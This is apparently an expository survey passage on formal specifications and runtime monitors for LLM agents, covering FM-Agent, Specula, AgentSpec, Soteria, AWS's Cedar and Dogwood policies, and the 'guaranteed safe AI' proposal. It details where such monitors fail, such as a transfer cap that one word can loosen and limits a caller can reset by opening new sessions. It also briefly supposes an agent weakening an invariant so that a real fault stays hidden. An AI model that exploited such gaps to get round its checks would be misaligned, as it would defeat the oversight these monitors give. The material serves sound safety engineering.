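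### Specifications that copy a bug

Language models can also infer a specification from a program when nobody has written the rules down. If the program is wrong, the specification may be wrong in the same way.

*FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from a C compiler that Anthropic built with its coding agent, Claude Code. One function checks whether a word is a reserved C keyword. To save time, it rejects any word that does not begin with one of 16 characters, so it wrongly rejects "nullptr". When Claude Code wrote a specification from this function alone, it listed the restriction on first characters as a requirement, so the faulty function would have passed a check against the specification.

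FM-Agent instead derives each specification mainly from how the rest of the program uses the function. The resulting specification did not include the restriction, and comparing it with the code exposed the bug. The method found 522 new bugs across several large systems that their developers had already tested. Its specifications are in English and a language model does the reasoning, so the results are not formal proofs, and FM-Agent runs test cases to confirm each suspected bug.

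### 48 systems and 249 bugs

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of formal specifications for software in which many processes run at once. Its agents read a system's code, documentation and bug reports, then write a model of how the software behaves and a set of invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state the software can reach. They write both in TLA+, a formal language for describing such systems.

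The agents then run the real software, record traces and check that the model can reproduce them. A model that allows every behavior would pass this test, so a model checker also looks for states that break the invariants. When it finds one, the agents try to reproduce the failure in the real program.

Cheng and colleagues applied Specula to 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new. They reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24 by the time the paper appeared. One bug was a deadlock in a library of the GCC compiler that had gone unnoticed for at least five years. Checking a system took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of $57.

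A confirmed bug that model checking revealed is good evidence that the violated invariant described something the developers wanted. This applies to 200 of the bugs, since the agents found the other 49 while reading and modelling the code. But the bug count doesn't show how many necessary invariants are missing, because a missing invariant produces no violation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Specula may not capture every property a system should have.

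Specula also revised its invariants for 36 of the 48 systems. In one network system, it first required that a link's two gateways never both be on standby. Model checking found legitimate exceptions, such as a handover after a failure, and the agents needed four revisions to correct the rule. Such corrections prevent false alarms, but an agent that mistook a real fault for a legitimate exception would weaken the rule and hide the fault. To reduce this risk, Specula requires evidence for each change, but that evidence may come from the program itself. 87% of the invariants cited the code or its comments as a source.

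A specification's quality score can reveal little about its usefulness, as a comparison on five of the systems shows. The score covers syntax, whether the model runs, how well it matches the code, and whether it satisfies invariants that the researchers wrote by hand. It does not cover the quality of the invariants that the agents wrote.

| Method | Quality score | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Specula with Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 62 |
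| Specula with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 10 |
| Specula with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with standard TLA+ tools | 82% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without these tools | 81% | 2 |

Sonnet scored only seven points below Opus but found about a sixth as many bugs. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to Sonnet's less complete model of the software.

### AgentSpec: rules for an agent's next action

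Specula looks for faults in software before anyone relies on it. An agent's behaviour is harder to examine in advance, because the language model generates its actions as the agent runs. Several groups have therefore built monitors that check each action before the agent carries it out.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (one or more conditions) and an enforcement (what to do if all the conditions are true). The monitor can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a set action, or have the language model reconsider. This rule protects objects from a household robot:

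```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Suppose the robot plans to find a mug, fill it with water, pick it up, find a laptop and pour the water on it. The monitor does nothing until the last step, when it stops the robot because the laptop is not on a list of objects that may get wet. The robot may water a houseplant, which is on the list.

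Much of the specification is therefore in the list, which is ordinary program code. The trigger also limits when the rule applies. The rule would not cover the robot dropping the full mug on the laptop, because "drop" is a separate action.

With handwritten rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in the test. Its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, so the result does not show how well the rules would work against unfamiliar risks.

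They also had OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, write rules from a few examples, then tested the rules on new cases. The relevant measures are precision, the share of blocked actions that were unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe actions that the rules blocked.

Wang and colleagues probably swapped the labels for precision and recall in their robot results. They report a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, which would mean that the rules failed to block 29% of unsafe tasks. But the paper also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases blocked, and that figure equals 215 of the 225 risky test cases, whereas no whole number of cases out of 225 gives 70.96%. If the labels are swapped, the rules missed about 4% of unsafe tasks, and about 29% of the tasks they blocked were safe.

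For an agent that runs computer code, o1's rules blocked 87% of risky cases. For a self-driving system, they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. The mistakes were of familiar kinds:

- A rule to protect important system files covered only files like those in the examples.
- A rule about heating objects on a stove did not recognise that a kettle full of wine was unsafe.
- A 30-kilometre-per-hour limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.
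- A rule against harmful pouring banned all pouring, including watering plants.

The first three leave out hazards, while the last blocks useful behaviour. Newer models might make fewer such mistakes, but these figures can't show how many.

### Rules about a sequence of actions

Some harms depend on the order of several actions, each harmless by itself. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, considers monitors such as AgentSpec practical but notes that their guarantees cover only one step or a short period. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of tool calls.

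*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having the agent write a complete plan, which a program verifier checks before the agent acts. For example, an airline's agent may cancel a booking only after a call has confirmed that the passenger on that booking has not yet flown. If the agent departs from the plan, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule, and the agent can see from the plan what it could do instead.

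In 207 tasks with four language models, Soteria's agents never broke a rule. The monitor enforces the same formulas that define a violation, so this result shows that enforcement worked but doesn't show whether the formulas were right. A language model had drafted the formulas and the researchers had checked them by hand, but while auditing the results, they still had to correct some wrongly translated rules and add some missing ones.

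Soteria's effect on usefulness varied by task. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks with Soteria and 64% without a monitor. On a set of longer computer tasks, it completed 19% with Soteria and 30% without a monitor, although the unmonitored agent completed only 12% without breaking a rule.

### How AWS customers check a translation

AWS sells a monitor of this kind, which checks each tool request against a set of rules before allowing it. According to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers can write the rules in English, and the service converts them to Cedar, a formal language for access rules. In 2026 AWS added Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can also refer to what the agent did earlier.

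Such a rule can fail because of one word. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives the example of a $5,000 cap on transfers. An agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers lets all three through because the total is still zero, while a rule that adds up requested transfers blocks the third.

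AWS's explanations of "requested" also seem to differ. In the guide to writing Dogwood rules in English, the word covers every attempt, including those the monitor denied. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* states that the system records a request event for each authorised request and an error event for a denied one. Suppose transfers are capped at a total of $50,000 over 12 hours, the monitor denies a transfer of $60,000, and the agent then tries to send $10. If the denied attempt counts towards the cap, the monitor will block the $10 transfer too; otherwise, the transfer can go through.

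These totals also cover only one session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. AWS warns that a caller could reset a limit by starting a new session. A bank's rule about "the past 12 hours" would probably not mention sessions, so a customer could approve the formula without noticing that the limit could be reset this way.

Customers can check a translation in several ways. The compiler confirms that the rule is valid and refers to real tools. AWS also uses automated reasoning to look for Cedar rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. InfoQ reports that this analysis does not work for Dogwood's rules about past events. AWS returns each Dogwood rule with the sentence it came from and tells customers to compare the two, because validation cannot confirm that the rule has the intended meaning.

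That leaves the hardest part to human readers, who tended to approve faulty formulas in the capture-the-flag experiment. Another language model could do part of this work instead. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a program to look for contradictions and rules that never apply, and a language model to check whether the meaning is right. This second model may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way as the model that translated it.

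Showing people what a rule allows may work better. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that analyses an access policy mathematically and describes the permitted requests in readable form. The tool rejects simplified descriptions that are not accurate enough. In a user study, it raised accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%. The study covered access to cloud systems, and rules about sequences of events could be harder to summarise.

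### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Some researchers want to extend this approach from single tools to an AI system's effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose combining three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
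3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may give a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

In Rushby's formula, A1, …, An, S ⊢ R, the world model supplies the assumptions and R is the safety specification. Soteria has small versions of all three parts: descriptions of what each tool does, formulas for the company's policy, and a program verifier. *LeanGuard* (2026) uses a proved procedure to decide whether an agent may call a tool, and its guarantees also hold only relative to its formal specification and trusted inputs.

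Critics doubt that anyone can make the first two parts good enough for open-ended harms. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson bases this objection on the gap between the model used in a proof and the physical world. To prove that a new molecule will not injure anyone, for example, the verifier would need a model of the human body detailed enough to predict the molecule's effects. Writing the specification is also difficult because nobody has a mathematical definition of harm that covers everything from poisoning to fraud and manipulation.

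Proponents reply that the world model can include every plausible outcome instead of predicting everything exactly, so that a proof covers all of those outcomes. AI systems could help write the models and specifications, which people could audit. Developers could start with limited uses, such as controlling a power grid, and switch to a safe fallback when observations contradict the model. Soteria does something similar on a small scale, stopping a task if a tool's result does not match its description.

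This reply is persuasive for limited uses, where engineers can list the important quantities and measure them. It is weaker for a general assistant that talks to millions of people. Under a cautious model, almost any useful answer could lead somebody to cause harm, so the verifier would reject nearly everything. The designers of the RSS driving rules solved the same problem by assuming that other drivers behave reasonably. A general assistant would need similar assumptions about its users, some of which would be false. AI would help people write the models and specifications faster, but people would still have to find what was missing from them. A fallback also comes too late if the first sign of a wrong model is an irreversible action.
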